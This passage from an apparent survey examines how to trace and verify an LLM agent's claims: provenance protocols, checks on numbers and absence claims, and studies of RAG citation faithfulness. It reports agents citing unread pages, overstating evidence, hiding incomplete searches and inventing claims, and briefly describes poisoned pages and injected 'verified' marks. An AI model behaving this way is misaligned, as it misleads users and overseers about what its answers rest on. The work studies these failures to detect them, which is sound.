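The same difficulty arises with images of scientific papers. In *VisProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that scored 76% for finding the right pages but only 5% for identifying the exact evidence on them and its relation to the answer.

A valid TRACER record also traces a sentence back only one step. The tool called most often in TRACE-BENCH describes an image in words, so a record may accurately quote a description that is wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that evidence may pass through summaries, memory and other agents before it reaches a claim, and that text matching cannot trace it through these changes. They consider reliable claim-level provenance for long runs an open problem. *TRACER* acknowledges that its checks don't prove that the model used the evidence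 it cites.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Copied numbers are easier to check than prose. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, describes a protocol for them, developed at the World Bank. It works as follows:

1. A tool returns data items. Each has an identifier, a value, a unit, and a description of what the value measures, for which place or organisation, and when.
2. The model writes each number inside a tag that contains the identifier of a data item.
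3. A verifier looks up the identifier and compares the two numbers. The verifier is ordinary code in the part of the application that displays the answer.
4. The display marks the number as verified if it matches and flags it if it doesn't. A number without a tag appears with no mark.

The model cannot control the mark. If a malicious web page caused the model to write a tick or the word "verified" next to a number, the verifier would ignore that text. Solatorio proves that every number with a mark passed the comparison, and that a number with a missing or invalid identifier never receives a mark.

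A policy sets how close the numbers must be. It can require equality or allow rounding, different scales (such as thousands), or a margin of error with a word such as "about". In Solatorio's demonstration, the database gave the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote 5.69%, and the verifier flagged it because the policy required equality.

The rounding rule is flawed because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. If the stored value is 5.7 and the policy rounds to whole numbers, an answer of 5.6 passes, because both become 6. The verifier should round only the stored value and require the model's number to equal the result.

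More seriously, the verifier compares the numbers but ignores the words around them. If the model writes "Borel was 6 days late" and tags the 6 with d1, the verifier marks the 6 even though d1 is Acme's delivery. Solatorio warns that users may mistake the mark for a guarantee of the whole statement. The protocol also depends on the model to add tags. Solatorio says models did so reasonably often in early experiments, but gives no figures.

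### Why a sum needs a derivation

For the supplier data, the protocol can verify "Acme's delivery was 6 days late" by matching the 6 to d1. It can't verify the total in C2, because no row contains the value 9. The verifier flags the total if the model tags it with d1, and the total appears unmarked if the model doesn't tag it, so in both cases readers can't tell a correct total from an invented one. Solatorio leaves sums and ratios to future work and suggests verifying them as calculations over data items.

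For C2, such a record could be:

```
value:      9
operation:  sum of days_late
operands:   d1 = 6, d2 = 0, d3 = 3
selection:  March deliveries by suppliers in Lyon
```

A program would check each operand against its row, rerun the selection to confirm that it returns exactly these three deliveries, and add the numbers. Without the selection, "The Lyon delays total 6 days" would also pass, with d1 and d2 as its operands, because 6 + 0 = 6.

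Alternatively, the agent could have the database compute the total. The 9 would then be a data item with its own identifier, and the model would only need to copy it. The query would be the derivation, and a system such as ProvSQL can trace the query's result to the rows.

*VeriGraph* (2026) takes a similar approach for agents that analyse data with code, linking each number in a report to the computation that produced it. One report on card payments makes about twenty numerical claims, such as a rate of 7.79% for fraudulent disputes. A reviewer can follow a link from a claim to the line of code that calculated its figure. If a sentence combines several findings, the reviewer can check each one and confirm that the sentence adds no new number.

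An agent can do the arithmetic correctly but choose the wrong calculation. Suppose it reports the average Lyon delay. The average is 3 days over all three deliveries but 4.5 days over the two late ones, and a program can reproduce either figure. *VeriFin* (2026), which checks claims against companies' financial filings, takes its formulas from a registry based on teaching materials from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts. It finds the filed value for each input, applies the formula and compares the result with the claim. If they disagree, it identifies the conflicting values and shows whether the claim is too high or too low. If it lacks a formula or a filed value, it gives no verdict and names what is missing.

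### Claims in financial systems

*ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) proposes a way to connect such checks to a company's audit process. The system splits an answer into claims and gives each one a status and a list of evidence, so that the company can accept the claim, send it to a reviewer or block it. It would split "revenue of USD 4.2B and net income of USD 0.8B" into two claims and check each number's value, unit and scale. It checks other claims by comparing their meaning with the evidence. If a claim fails its check, a language model makes the final decision.

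The system takes names and keywords from the question and the answer, searches the stored data for matching passages, and ranks the results. Because it does not ask the agent for its sources, it finds evidence that could support a claim but may not be what the agent used. The stored data also includes the agents' own reasoning and outputs, so if one agent misread a filing and another repeated the error, the first agent's text could count as support.

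Saxena and colleagues tested the system on a group of eight agents that give investment advice, and on general questions with Wikipedia as the reference:

| | Investment advice | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 23,093 | 3,082 |
| Supporting source among the top five results | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Claims with support | 87.4% | 69.6% |

Saxena and colleagues count every unsupported claim as a hallucination. On Wikipedia, the share of unsupported claims (30.4%) is close to the share of failed searches (27.3%), so some or even many of the unsupported claims may be true. A language model from the researchers' own company judged both measures. Saxena and colleagues present the results as preliminary and don't compare them with other methods or check them against human judgement. The results show that the system can run on thousands of claims, but not how often its verdicts are right.

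### Certificates for derived facts

*PAGR*, a theoretical design for retrieving facts, requires a proof for every conclusion. Wang and Wu (2026), in *PAGR*, give each fact one of three labels. A *base* fact comes directly from a source, a *derived* fact follows from base facts by declared rules, and a *hypothesis* is anything that a model merely proposes. Each derived fact carries a certificate, which is a tree with sources at the ends and a rule at each step. Here is one for C1:

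```
Lyon has a supplier that delivered late in March
   rule: a supplier is in a city and delivered late in March
         → the city has a supplier that delivered late in March
      s1: Acme is in Lyon
      d1: Acme delivered 6 days late in March
```

A second certificate would use s2 and d3. A program checks that each source is in the approved collection and that each step applies a declared rule. Finding a proof may take a long time, but checking one takes time proportional to its size. Each base fact also has an evidence record with the source's identity, the passage's location, a timestamp and a cryptographic hash of the text.

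Wang and Wu prove that replacing the search method or the language model cannot make the system accept an uncertified fact as certified. It can only change which certified facts the system finds. This is because the system admits a fact only after checking its certificate, and no model takes part in that check.

A certificate establishes that a fact is true only if the sources are correct and the rules are sound. Suppose a developer added the rule that a port strike causes every late delivery in the same month. The system could then certify C4 from the news page and the delivery table, and every step would pass.

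A database row already has a fixed structure, but a model usually has to extract facts from a news page before any rule can apply to them. Wang and Wu distinguish what a passage asserts from what a model extracts from it. They require an independent check, such as review by a person or a second model, before an extracted fact becomes a base fact. They also recommend measuring how often this check accepts facts that the passage doesn't assert.

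The design's rules can combine facts but can't add numbers or support conclusions from missing data, so they cover C1 but not C2 or C3. The certificates apply to the facts the language model receives, not to the sentences it writes, so the model could still turn a certified fact about Lyon into a sentence about Turin. Wang and Wu recommend testing for such errors separately. They have not yet run experiments on the design.

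### Which checks a program can decide

Some of these checks have a definite procedure, while others require a person or a model to interpret language:

| A plain program can decide whether | A judgement of meaning must settle whether |
|---|---|
| the record parses and every sentence has an entry | the answer has been divided into the right claims |
| the named tool call is in the log | "the delays" means the Lyon delays or all delays |
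| the quoted span is in that call's observation | the span supports a summary or an inference |
| a copied number matches its data item | the sentence describes that data item correctly |
| a total follows from the selected rows | the selection and the formula fit the wording |
| each step of a certificate applies a declared rule | the rule is sound and the source asserts the fact |

TRACER's judge has to interpret every new record, whereas a person can approve a formula or a rule once and a program can then apply it in every run. For example, the supplier company could decide once that "Lyon delays" means the days late on all March deliveries from suppliers in Lyon, and put that definition into a fixed query and a fixed sentence. The number in C2 would then need no further interpretation.

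## Checking claims about counts, majorities and absences

Suppose the agent had also claimed that most March deliveries were late. No single row can support this. Rows d1 and d3 each show a late delivery, but the claim also depends on how many other deliveries there were and how many of those arrived on time. Claims with "none", "all" or "the highest" also describe a whole collection. A document might state that most deliveries were late, but then the claim relies on that document's count being correct. A record that quotes a few passages, as TRACER's do, can be accurate in every line without showing whether such a claim is true.

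Retrieving the most relevant passages is not enough to check such claims. *CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks questions that need figures from every document in a collection, such as how many companies raised more cash from financing than from operations. With retrieved passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 56% of the questions correctly for collections of up to 128,000 tokens, but only 1% for collections of up to 10 million. For some of the largest collections, the system retrieved fewer passages than there were documents, so the model could have answered correctly only by luck. Newer models would do better on the smaller collections, but they would still be unable to count documents that were not retrieved.

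Agents that plan their own searches also miss documents. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) asked agents to find every document of a given kind in a large collection, such as every medical paper that reports a certain drug reaction. On average, agents found 63% of the relevant documents when running GPT-6.1 Sol, 70% with GPT-6 Astra and 82% with Claude Opus 5.5. The two OpenAI agents rarely acknowledged that their results might be incomplete, even when they had reviewed less than half of the collection.

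The agents were much better at judging documents than at finding them. When Zhang and colleagues gave them 100 documents to sort, their F1 scores were 93–94%, compared with 64% for the best agent in the full search. Part of this gap arises because half of the 100 documents were relevant, compared with about 5% of the collections, and the same rate of false alarms lowers F1 far more when relevant documents are rare. But a simple program that had a weaker model judge every document found 81% of the relevant ones, almost as many as the best agent.

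### Turning a claim into a query

Lee, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *EVERGREEN*, describe a system that goes through a collection row by row. They built it to check summaries that a language model writes about a database table, such as a few thousand restaurant reviews. It checks each claim in three steps:

1. A language model translates the claim into a query.
2. As the query runs, a language model answers a narrow question about each row, such as whether a review complains about the service.
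3. Ordinary database operators count the answers and compare the result with the claim.

The model therefore never has to count anything or keep thousands of rows in its context. If the supplier company recorded deliveries as clerks' notes instead of numbers, the query for "most March deliveries were late" could be, in simplified form:

```
deliveries in March
  map:        late  = model("Does this {note} describe a late delivery?")
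  aggregate:  share = proportion of rows where late is true
  check:      share > 0.5
```

*Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (Koshorek, Granot and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also translates questions into formal queries, but it converts the documents into a structured form in advance. Evergreen's queries can cover information that nobody thought to extract beforehand.

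Lee and colleagues identify six types of claim. In the table below, R is the set of rows the claim is about, t is one of those rows, and φ(t) means that t satisfies the condition. The symbol ∃ means "for at least one", ∀ means "for every", and ∃≥k means "for at least k".

| Type | Logical form | Supplier example |
|---|---|---|
| Existential | ∃t ∈ R: φ(t) | Some March delivery was late |
| Universal | ∀t ∈ R: φ(t) | Every Turin delivery was on time |
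| Cardinal | ∃≥k t ∈ R: φ(t) | At least two March deliveries were late |
| Proportional | ∃>ρ t ∈ R: φ(t) | Most March deliveries were late (ρ = 1/2) |
| Ordinal | rank(G, φ) = r | Lyon had the most late deliveries of any city (r = 1) |
| Nested | Q₁ G: (Q₂ t ∈ G: φ(t)) | Every Lyon supplier had at least one late delivery |

G is a group of rows, such as one city's deliveries, and Q₁ and Q₂ can be any quantifiers from the first four types. Cardinal and proportional claims can also use "exactly", "fewer than" and other comparisons. C3 is a universal claim, since "no Turin supplier delivered late" means every Turin delivery was on time. C2 is about a total, and the types use only counts and proportions, so it fits none of them and still needs the kind of sum described in the section on databases.

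Evergreen checks the finished summary against the table, so it tests whether the table supports the summary's claims, not whether the model relied on the table to write them. It would give the same verdict if the model had guessed.

### Tags for conditions that fail

The row tags described so far can't show why a claim is false, because every false claim has the same tag, 0. They also can't represent the evidence for C3, which is that d4 was *not* late.

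Grädel and Tannen (2018), in *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking*, solve both problems by giving each fact a pair of tags. For the condition "was late", the positive tag d1 records that the first delivery was late, and the negative tag ¬d4 records that the fourth was not. A fact's positive tag times its negative tag is always 0, because no delivery can be both late and not late. The lineage of a claim then follows from three rules:

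- For "and" and "every", multiply.
- For "or" and "some", add.
- For "not", rewrite the claim until "not" applies only to single facts, then use the other two rules.

The third rule turns "not every delivery was late" into "some delivery was not late". This rewriting is necessary because the lineage of a claim does not always determine the lineage of its negation, as *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (Grädel and Tannen, 2019) points out. So when a claim is false, Evergreen traces its negation, which is true. The negation's lineage shows why the original claim is false.

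Paired tags also avoid the earlier problem with subtraction, where Acme stayed in a list of suppliers without late deliveries because s1 ⊖ d1 simplified to s1. With paired tags, Acme stays in the list only if d1 was not late. Because d1 was late, that condition has the tag 0, and Acme drops out.

The same method can show what would have to change to make a false claim true. In *Provenance Analysis and Semiring Semantics for First-Order Logic* (Grädel and Tannen, 2024), a node in a network is dominant if it links to every other node and none of them links back. In one example, the claim that node *a* is not dominant is true and has the tag ¬p + t, where ¬p stands for a missing link from *a* to *b* and t for an existing link from *b* to *a*. Either fact is enough to explain why *a* is not dominant. Node *a* becomes dominant only if both terms become 0, which means adding the link from *a* to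 *b* and deleting the link from *b* to *a*.

### The lineage of "none"

For C3, the query first selects March deliveries by Turin suppliers. Only one row remains, joined from s3 and d4, and that delivery was on time. The lineage of C3 is therefore

s3·¬d4

Row s3 shows why the delivery is within the claim's scope, and ¬d4 records that it was not late. This is more useful than BLIP's result for C3, which could be an empty set.

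However, s3 does not support C3 the way s1 supports C1. C3 would still be true if Cato had been in Lyon, but it would be false if Acme or Borel had been in Turin, since both delivered late. If the three rules are applied to the whole claim, without first selecting the Turin rows, the result includes negative tags for "Acme is in Turin" and "Borel is in Turin". Evergreen takes the selection as given and traces only the rows that pass it.

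### The lineage of "most"

Lee and colleagues derived rules for counting because Grädel and Tannen do not give any. The lineage of "at least k rows satisfy the condition" is a sum with one product for each set of k rows. The claim that most of the four March deliveries were late requires at least three late deliveries. Every set of three contains d2 or d4, which were on time, so every product is 0 and the claim is false.

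The negation is that fewer than three deliveries were late. Evergreen explains it with

d1·¬d2·d3·¬d4

All four delivery rows appear, because this explanation shows exactly which deliveries were late and which were not. Here are the explanations for the basic types of claim:

| Claim | Explanation if true | Explanation if false |
|---|---|---|
| Some row satisfies the condition | one positive tag | a negative tag for every row |
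| Every row satisfies it | a positive tag for every row | one negative tag |
| At least k rows satisfy it | k positive tags | a tag for every row, positive or negative |
| Exactly k rows satisfy it | a tag for every row, positive or negative | a tag for every row, positive or negative |

Lee and colleagues call these explanations minimal, meaning that no smaller part of one is also an explanation under the same formula. A different formula can give a shorter explanation. Two on-time deliveries out of four are enough to rule out a majority being late, so ¬d2·¬d4 is sufficient. Applying Grädel and Tannen's third rule directly to "it is not the case that at least three were late" gives this shorter explanation, once exponents and redundant terms are dropped.

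Both versions rely on there being exactly four March deliveries. If there had been two more, both late, four of six would have been late and the claim would be true, although all four tags above would still be correct. A lineage record for "most" should therefore include the number of rows in scope and the query that selected them.

### How accurate the verdicts are

Lee and colleagues tested Evergreen on 32 claims about three sets of restaurant reviews from Yelp and three sets of customer-support conversations from Twitter. Each set had between 1,197 and 3,167 rows. The data supported half of the claims, and the F1 scores below measure how well each method identified the unsupported ones. For each outside method, the table shows the model that did best.

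| Method | Model | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Evergreen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 |
| Evergreen | Qwen3-VL | 0.87 |
| A model writes and runs its own checking code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.83 |
| A model reads as much of the table as fits in its context | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.81 |
| A model searches for relevant rows | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.76 |

With Opus 4.6, Evergreen caught all 16 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected two of the 16 supported ones. The result with Qwen3-VL, a much weaker model, is less clear. Evergreen's accuracy was 86%, compared with 84% for the best outside method, a difference of less than one claim, but Evergreen cost about a seventh as much.

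The outside methods mostly failed because they did not cover the whole table. The model that read the table directly missed a review praising a restaurant's chicken salad because the review was beyond its context limit. The model that used search estimated proportions from the rows it happened to retrieve. The model that wrote code could have checked every row but sometimes checked only a sample.

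Lee and colleagues established the correct verdicts with a version of Evergreen that used handwritten queries and had three stronger models vote on each row, rather than having people read thousands of rows. The comparison therefore partly measures agreement with Evergreen's own approach. The first author checked 104 of the votes without seeing the models' answers and agreed with 98% of them, which is good evidence for the individual judgements but not for exact counts. For example, one claim is that 776 customers complained about drivers, in a set of 2,687 conversations. If the votes were wrong for even 1% of those conversations, there would be about 27 errors, and the true number might not be 776.

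### What remains unchecked

**The translation may be wrong.** Lee and colleagues reviewed all the generated queries and found that each matched its handwritten version. But they had given the model thresholds for vague words, such as "at least 10%" for "common", so they did not test whether it would choose sensible thresholds itself. Ties are another risk. Evergreen ranks a group by how many distinct values are higher than its own, so Acme and Borel, with one late delivery each, both rank first. The claim "Acme had the most late deliveries" would pass, although most readers would take it to mean that Acme had more than Borel. A reviewer would notice the problem only by comparing the query with the sentence.

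**The model may misjudge a row.** A few errors rarely change the verdict on a large majority, but a single one can overturn "none" or "all". Suppose a model wrongly finds a mention of vegan options in one review out of every thousand. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false mention in 1,609 reviews is

1 − 0.999^1609 ≈ 0.80

This kind of error occurred in the tests when Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the true claim that none of a restaurant's 1,609 reviews mention vegan options. It judged every review and reported a false counterexample, and Evergreen rejected the claim. The lineage helps here because it identifies the review responsible, which a person can then read. In a separate test, the tags were correct for 94% of the cited rows with Opus 4.6 and 82% with Haiku 4.5.

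Mistakes in selecting rows are harder to find. If a clerk had written "Torino" and the model decided that this was not Turin, the delivery would be dropped before the count and have no tag. With its cost-saving features on, Evergreen using Opus 4.6 kept 90% of the rows it should have selected, and a reader who checked every citation would not find the other 10%.

Evergreen stops a query once the remaining rows can't change the result. For the claim "most March deliveries were late", it could stop after seeing d2 and d4 and return only ¬d2·¬d4. Stopping early is sound as long as the row count is right.

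For claims about every row, Evergreen can also stop after judging a random sample. It estimates a range for the proportion of all rows that satisfy the claim, using a method that keeps repeated checking from raising the risk of error, and accepts the claim when the bottom of the range reaches 95%. It could therefore confirm "no review mentions vegan options" even if 80 of the 1,609 reviews did. The explanation would list only the sampled reviews, all of them consistent with the claim.

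The wording of the query also affects how many reviews Evergreen judges. If the model had translated the claim as a denial of "some review mentions vegan options", Evergreen would have looked for a mention and, on finding none, judged every review. A record for an absence claim should therefore state how many rows the model judged and what tolerance it applied. If one exception would matter, as with a drug's side effects, the developer should turn sampling off.

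**Rows may be missing from the collection.** C3 would still pass if a late Turin delivery was missing because the deliveries table covered only one warehouse or the database returned only the first thousand rows. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, set two conditions for concluding "no" from an absence. The evidence must be complete for the scope it covers, and that scope must contain everything the question asks about. A complete list of a conference's main-track papers, for example, can't show that no paper in any track had a certain title. Models from three families often failed to apply these conditions, particularly when the text only implied that a list was partial.

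Other work applies similar rules to an agent's actions. In *Knowing When to Yield* (2026), an agent in a simulated household may record that an object is not in a container only after opening the container and receiving a complete list of its contents. *GroundEval* (2026) tests whether an agent has searched all the expected places before reporting that something does not exist, such as a review of an incident. Both require someone to specify in advance which listings are complete or where to look.

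Even a full record of the search for C3 can't show that every March delivery gets entered in the table, so someone at the company would have to confirm that.

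## How lineage differs from citations in retrieval-augmented generation

Many products already cite sources for a model's claims. Most use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the model's context. The model then answers and cites passages after each sentence with a marker, such as a bracketed number. Unlike a lineage record, a marker usually shows, at best, that a passage agrees with the sentence.

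### How citations are produced and scored

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, the first reproducible benchmark for scoring citations automatically. It has 3,000 questions and uses Wikipedia and a large web crawl as the collections to search. Gao and colleagues split the text into 100-word passages, partly so that a person could check a citation quickly.

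One study compared several ways of producing citations. In the simplest, the model received the five best-matching passages and an instruction to cite them as it wrote. In another, the model answered from memory, and a search program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. On one set of questions, ChatGPT's answers were almost equally correct with both methods, but the cited passages supported 74% of sentences with the first method and only 27% with the second.

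ALCE scores citations with an entailment model, a language model trained to judge whether one text implies another:

- **Citation recall** is the share of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. A sentence without a citation counts as unsupported.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that are relevant and belong to a supported sentence. A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not support the sentence alone and the other cited passages support it without that one.

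Both scores compare finished text with passages, so they would be the same if the model had never read the passages. Precision can also penalise good lineage. Suppose each row in the supplier example were a passage, and the agent cited s1, d1, s2 and d3 for C1, ignoring ALCE's limit of three citations per sentence. No row supports C1 alone, and any three of the four still include a pair that does. All four citations therefore count as irrelevant, and precision is 0. Citing only s1 and d1 would score 100%, although it leaves out Borel.

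ALCE remains influential. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, counted nine studies that had reused it as a benchmark.

### Support and dependence in one table

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call a source *corroborative* if it supports an output and *contributive* if it influenced the model to produce that output. They mainly discuss influence from training data, but the distinction works equally well for data in the context:

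| | The claim depended on the source | The claim did not depend on the source |
|---|---|---|
| **The source supports the claim** | The model reads in d1 that Acme was 6 days late, reports this and cites d1. | The model remembers from training that Lyon is in France and cites a fetched page that happens to mention it. |
| **The source does not support the claim** | The model reads about the port strike, blames it for the delays (C4) and cites the news page. | The model reports that no Turin supplier delivered late (C3) and cites the news page. |

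A citation score separates the top row from the bottom row. Lineage is meant to separate the left column from the right.

Faithful citations, as Wallat and colleagues define them, belong in the top left cell. The citation for Lyon is correct but *post-rationalised*, their term for a citation the model found to fit an answer it already had. A reader can't detect this from the answer, because a model that got the fact from the page would produce the same sentence and citation.

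### What a citation leaves out

A citation names a document. A citation for C2 might name the delivery database, but it would omit the query, the five rows, the addition and the date the agent read the table.

Even the cited document can be misleading, because agents often cite pages they have barely seen. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined how agents used the pages they cited in 65 research reports. GPT Luna 5.6 opened only 19% of the pages it cited and worked almost entirely from search snippets, with a median length of 585 characters. Claude Sonnet 5 explicitly fetched 2% of the pages it cited. A lineage record would name the snippet, so readers would know the model had not seen the rest of the page.

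Citations can omit sources that support an answer's claims. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbots, along with responses from the same companies' models to a fixed set of prompts. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. A reader who followed only the citations would miss those pages. This does not prove that the models used them, since Amani and colleagues tested whether the pages supported the claims, not whether the claims depended on them.

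Intermediate results matter most when several agents work on one report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three open-source systems of this kind in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*. Some agents search, others write notes, and an "orchestrator" writes the final report. In one example, a searching agent invented a claim and the later agents repeated it. In another system, some final reports cited the identifiers of an agent's notes instead of the original documents.

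Hirsch and colleagues looked for where such errors began by working backwards from the report and comparing each agent's output with its input. They could do this only because they had the run records. They also took the source documents from those records instead of downloading them again, because a page may have changed or disappeared after the agent read it.

### Moving a citation with a few words

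Wallat and colleagues devised the planting test from the first section and ran it in 2024 on Command R+, a model trained for RAG. They planted short phrases from the model's answers, such as "Emperor penguin", in other documents and asked the same questions again. The phrase alone doesn't support the claim, so a citation to the altered document suggests the model was matching words.

When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random document, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else.

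These figures have no baseline, so they may include citations that the model would have made anyway. In their 2026 reproduction with a smaller model, Khan and Bhuyan added a control in which the model received the same context without the planted words:

effect of planting = citation rate with the words − citation rate without them

The control rate for relevant but uncited documents is zero by design, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model had answered that prompt without citing the document. For random documents, the rate was 0.2%.

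The control matters most for documents that the answer already cited elsewhere. The researchers chose these documents for being cited, so the control citation rate was 100% when any citation in the answer counted. The 79–90% rate with planted words therefore doesn't show that planting increased citations. When the researchers counted only citations for the claim in question, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

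The first section's rate of about one in seven is for relevant but uncited documents. On another set of Wikipedia-based questions, it was one in eleven.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was 3 points worse on web text. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of 7 points or more. This makes sense because the reward did not depend on the citations. However, every model received five fixed passages, so agents that choose their own searches might behave differently.

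In the planting test, the model may have cited the altered document because it was following its instructions clumsily. Its prompt required answers to come only from the passages, and after planting, the altered document did contain the words of the claim. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check by hand how often it applies. The test also changes only where the citation points, so it does not show whether the answer came from memory.

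### Changing the fact in the passage

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model's answer came from the retrieved passages. They replaced a fact in the passages, usually a year, with a false one and asked the question again. If the model gave the false version, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had relied on memory.

Across six models with up to 15 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory, not counting unclear cases. Within one family of models, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. The four larger models cited passages for 89–100% of the claims that came from memory, about as often as for other claims.

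The rates depend on how far the false year is from the true one. For one model, 4.6% of claims came from memory when the year was off by 2 to 5 years, but 16.3% did when it was off by 120 to 200, presumably because the larger error made the passage less believable. In about a quarter of cases, the answer from the largest model in the family included both the passage's year and the year from memory, with an objection that the source seemed wrong.

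Abbas and colleagues found that an entailment model was no better than chance at identifying claims that a language model had made from memory. They conclude that checking whether a passage supports a claim cannot reveal that the claim came from memory. That must be true of correct citations, which pass such a check by definition, but I don't think this experiment demonstrates it. The researchers had removed the original year from every passage, so any claim that repeated it was unsupported, and a good check should have rejected it. The experiment shows that the entailment model failed to detect a wrong year.

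Abbas and colleagues also compared ten methods of detecting claims from memory without changing the passages. The best kind compares how likely the model is to write the disputed word with and without the passages. On average, methods of this kind ranked a claim from memory above a claim from the passages 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Abbas and colleagues consider this too inaccurate to act on, because claims from memory are rare and the methods measure what the model had memorized, which may differ from what it used.

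### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to begin a citation or to end the sentence.

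The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. When the document said "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the question asked for Uganda's capital, early layers marked "Uganda" as a match, and later layers used that mark to decide whether to cite. The model's internal state at the point where it wrote the answer mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. They suggest that citing may run in parallel with answering instead of following from it.

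Citing and answering can be adjusted separately to some extent. Strengthening the parts of the network involved in citing restored over 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Matching names could also explain why planted words attract citations. But this evidence comes from one small model, mostly with one document at a time, and van Dort and Heuss did not map how the model produces its answers, so they can't rule out that the two processes overlap.

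### How often cited pages support research agents' claims

Deep-research agents search the web at length and write long reports with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in this role. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims that cited them, depending on the model.

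As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150 and the models searched more, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models are now several releases old.

The scoring was strict. A language model judged the claims and counted uncertain cases as failures. The researchers also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, some of which the agent may not have meant it to cover.

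Other measurements vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On a 2026 benchmark, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Hirsch and colleagues measured citation recall, which also counts missing citations as failures, and found 59%, 29% and 7% for their three systems. The tasks and scoring rules differ so much that no single figure describes how accurate research agents' citations are.

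Checking citations one at a time can also miss a claim that goes further than its sources. One report in Singha Roy and colleagues' study claimed that three techniques together would keep a large model fast. The sources showed that each could reduce costs in some settings, but no source had tested them together. By their measure, about a quarter of the main conclusions from OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 and GPT Sol 5.6 materially overstated the evidence, compared with about nine in ten from Gemini Deep Research. A language model assigned these scores, and a human annotator agreed with only 62% of its warnings, so the true shares may be lower.

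Giving Luna the full text of the pages it had cited, along with instructions to match its claims to the evidence, reduced its share of overstated conclusions from 29% to 12%. For Sonnet 5, the share fell from 61% to 25%.

### When support is enough

A reader who only wants to know whether Acme delivered late needs d1, regardless of whether the model used it or guessed. Gao and colleagues list easy verification as one of the main benefits of citations, and a post-rationalised citation can still provide it.

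A source the model did not use may even be better to cite. If an agent learned a figure from a blog, a link to the official statistics is more useful to the reader. People also look up reputable references for facts they remember. On this view, the low support rates of research agents are a much more urgent problem than unfaithful citations.

I find this persuasive for single facts that a reader will check. But a passage chosen because it agrees with the answer is weaker evidence than it appears. If a model generates a wrong date from its weights and then cites the one retrieved passage that gives the same date, the citation passes a support check even if every other retrieved passage contradicts that date.

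### When dependence matters

Suppose the news site withdraws its report of the port strike. The company then has to find every answer that the report influenced. A search for citations to the page would miss answers that used the page without citing it. It would also return some answers that cited the page but didn't use it. Those answers need a new citation, but their claims may not have to change.

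Poisoned data creates the same need, but with an attacker trying to hide the connection between the data and the answer. An agent might base a claim on a planted page and then cite a reputable one that seems to support it. To find the affected answers, investigators would need to know which runs had the planted page in their context, and which claims would have been different without it.

To fix an error, developers need to know what the output depended on. Worledge and colleagues point out that checking an output against outside sources does little to explain why the model produced it, so a developer who finds a false claim this way still does not know what to change. In one system, Hirsch and colleagues' tracing showed that the agent that wrote notes made mistakes in 71% of the sentences they sampled, while the snippets it worked from were faulty only 4% of the time. So they gave the orchestrator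 the snippets instead of the notes, and citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. They tested only 50 questions, so some of that gain could be chance.

An audit may concern only what influenced an answer. If the company drops Borel after reading the agent's answer, Borel might ask whether a competitor's web page affected the decision. The company could cite d3 to show that Borel delivered late, but that would not show whether the page had any influence. For that, the company would need a record of whether the agent had read the page and a test of whether the answer changes without it.

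## Where lineage goes missing

A claim's lineage can be missing or incomplete even if the log is accurate and lists every event of the run. Some claims don't come from any logged data, some lose the link to their source during the run, and some have a valid record that leaves out the evidence against them.

### What the model already knew

Suppose the agent adds that Lyon is in France. Neither the tables nor the news page contains this fact, so the record has no row to list. The model presumably learned it in training. "No source" would be a correct entry, but it would not help a reader tell a remembered fact from an invented one.

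LMLineage, the system by Hou and colleagues, reserves a share of every sentence for the model's own knowledge. It runs beside the agent and never has to run the model again. For each sentence of the answer, it takes these steps:

1. In each input, such as the user's question or a web page, find the stretch of words that best matches the sentence.
2. Convert the sentence and each stretch into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compare them.
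3. Choose the input with the most similar stretch as the source.
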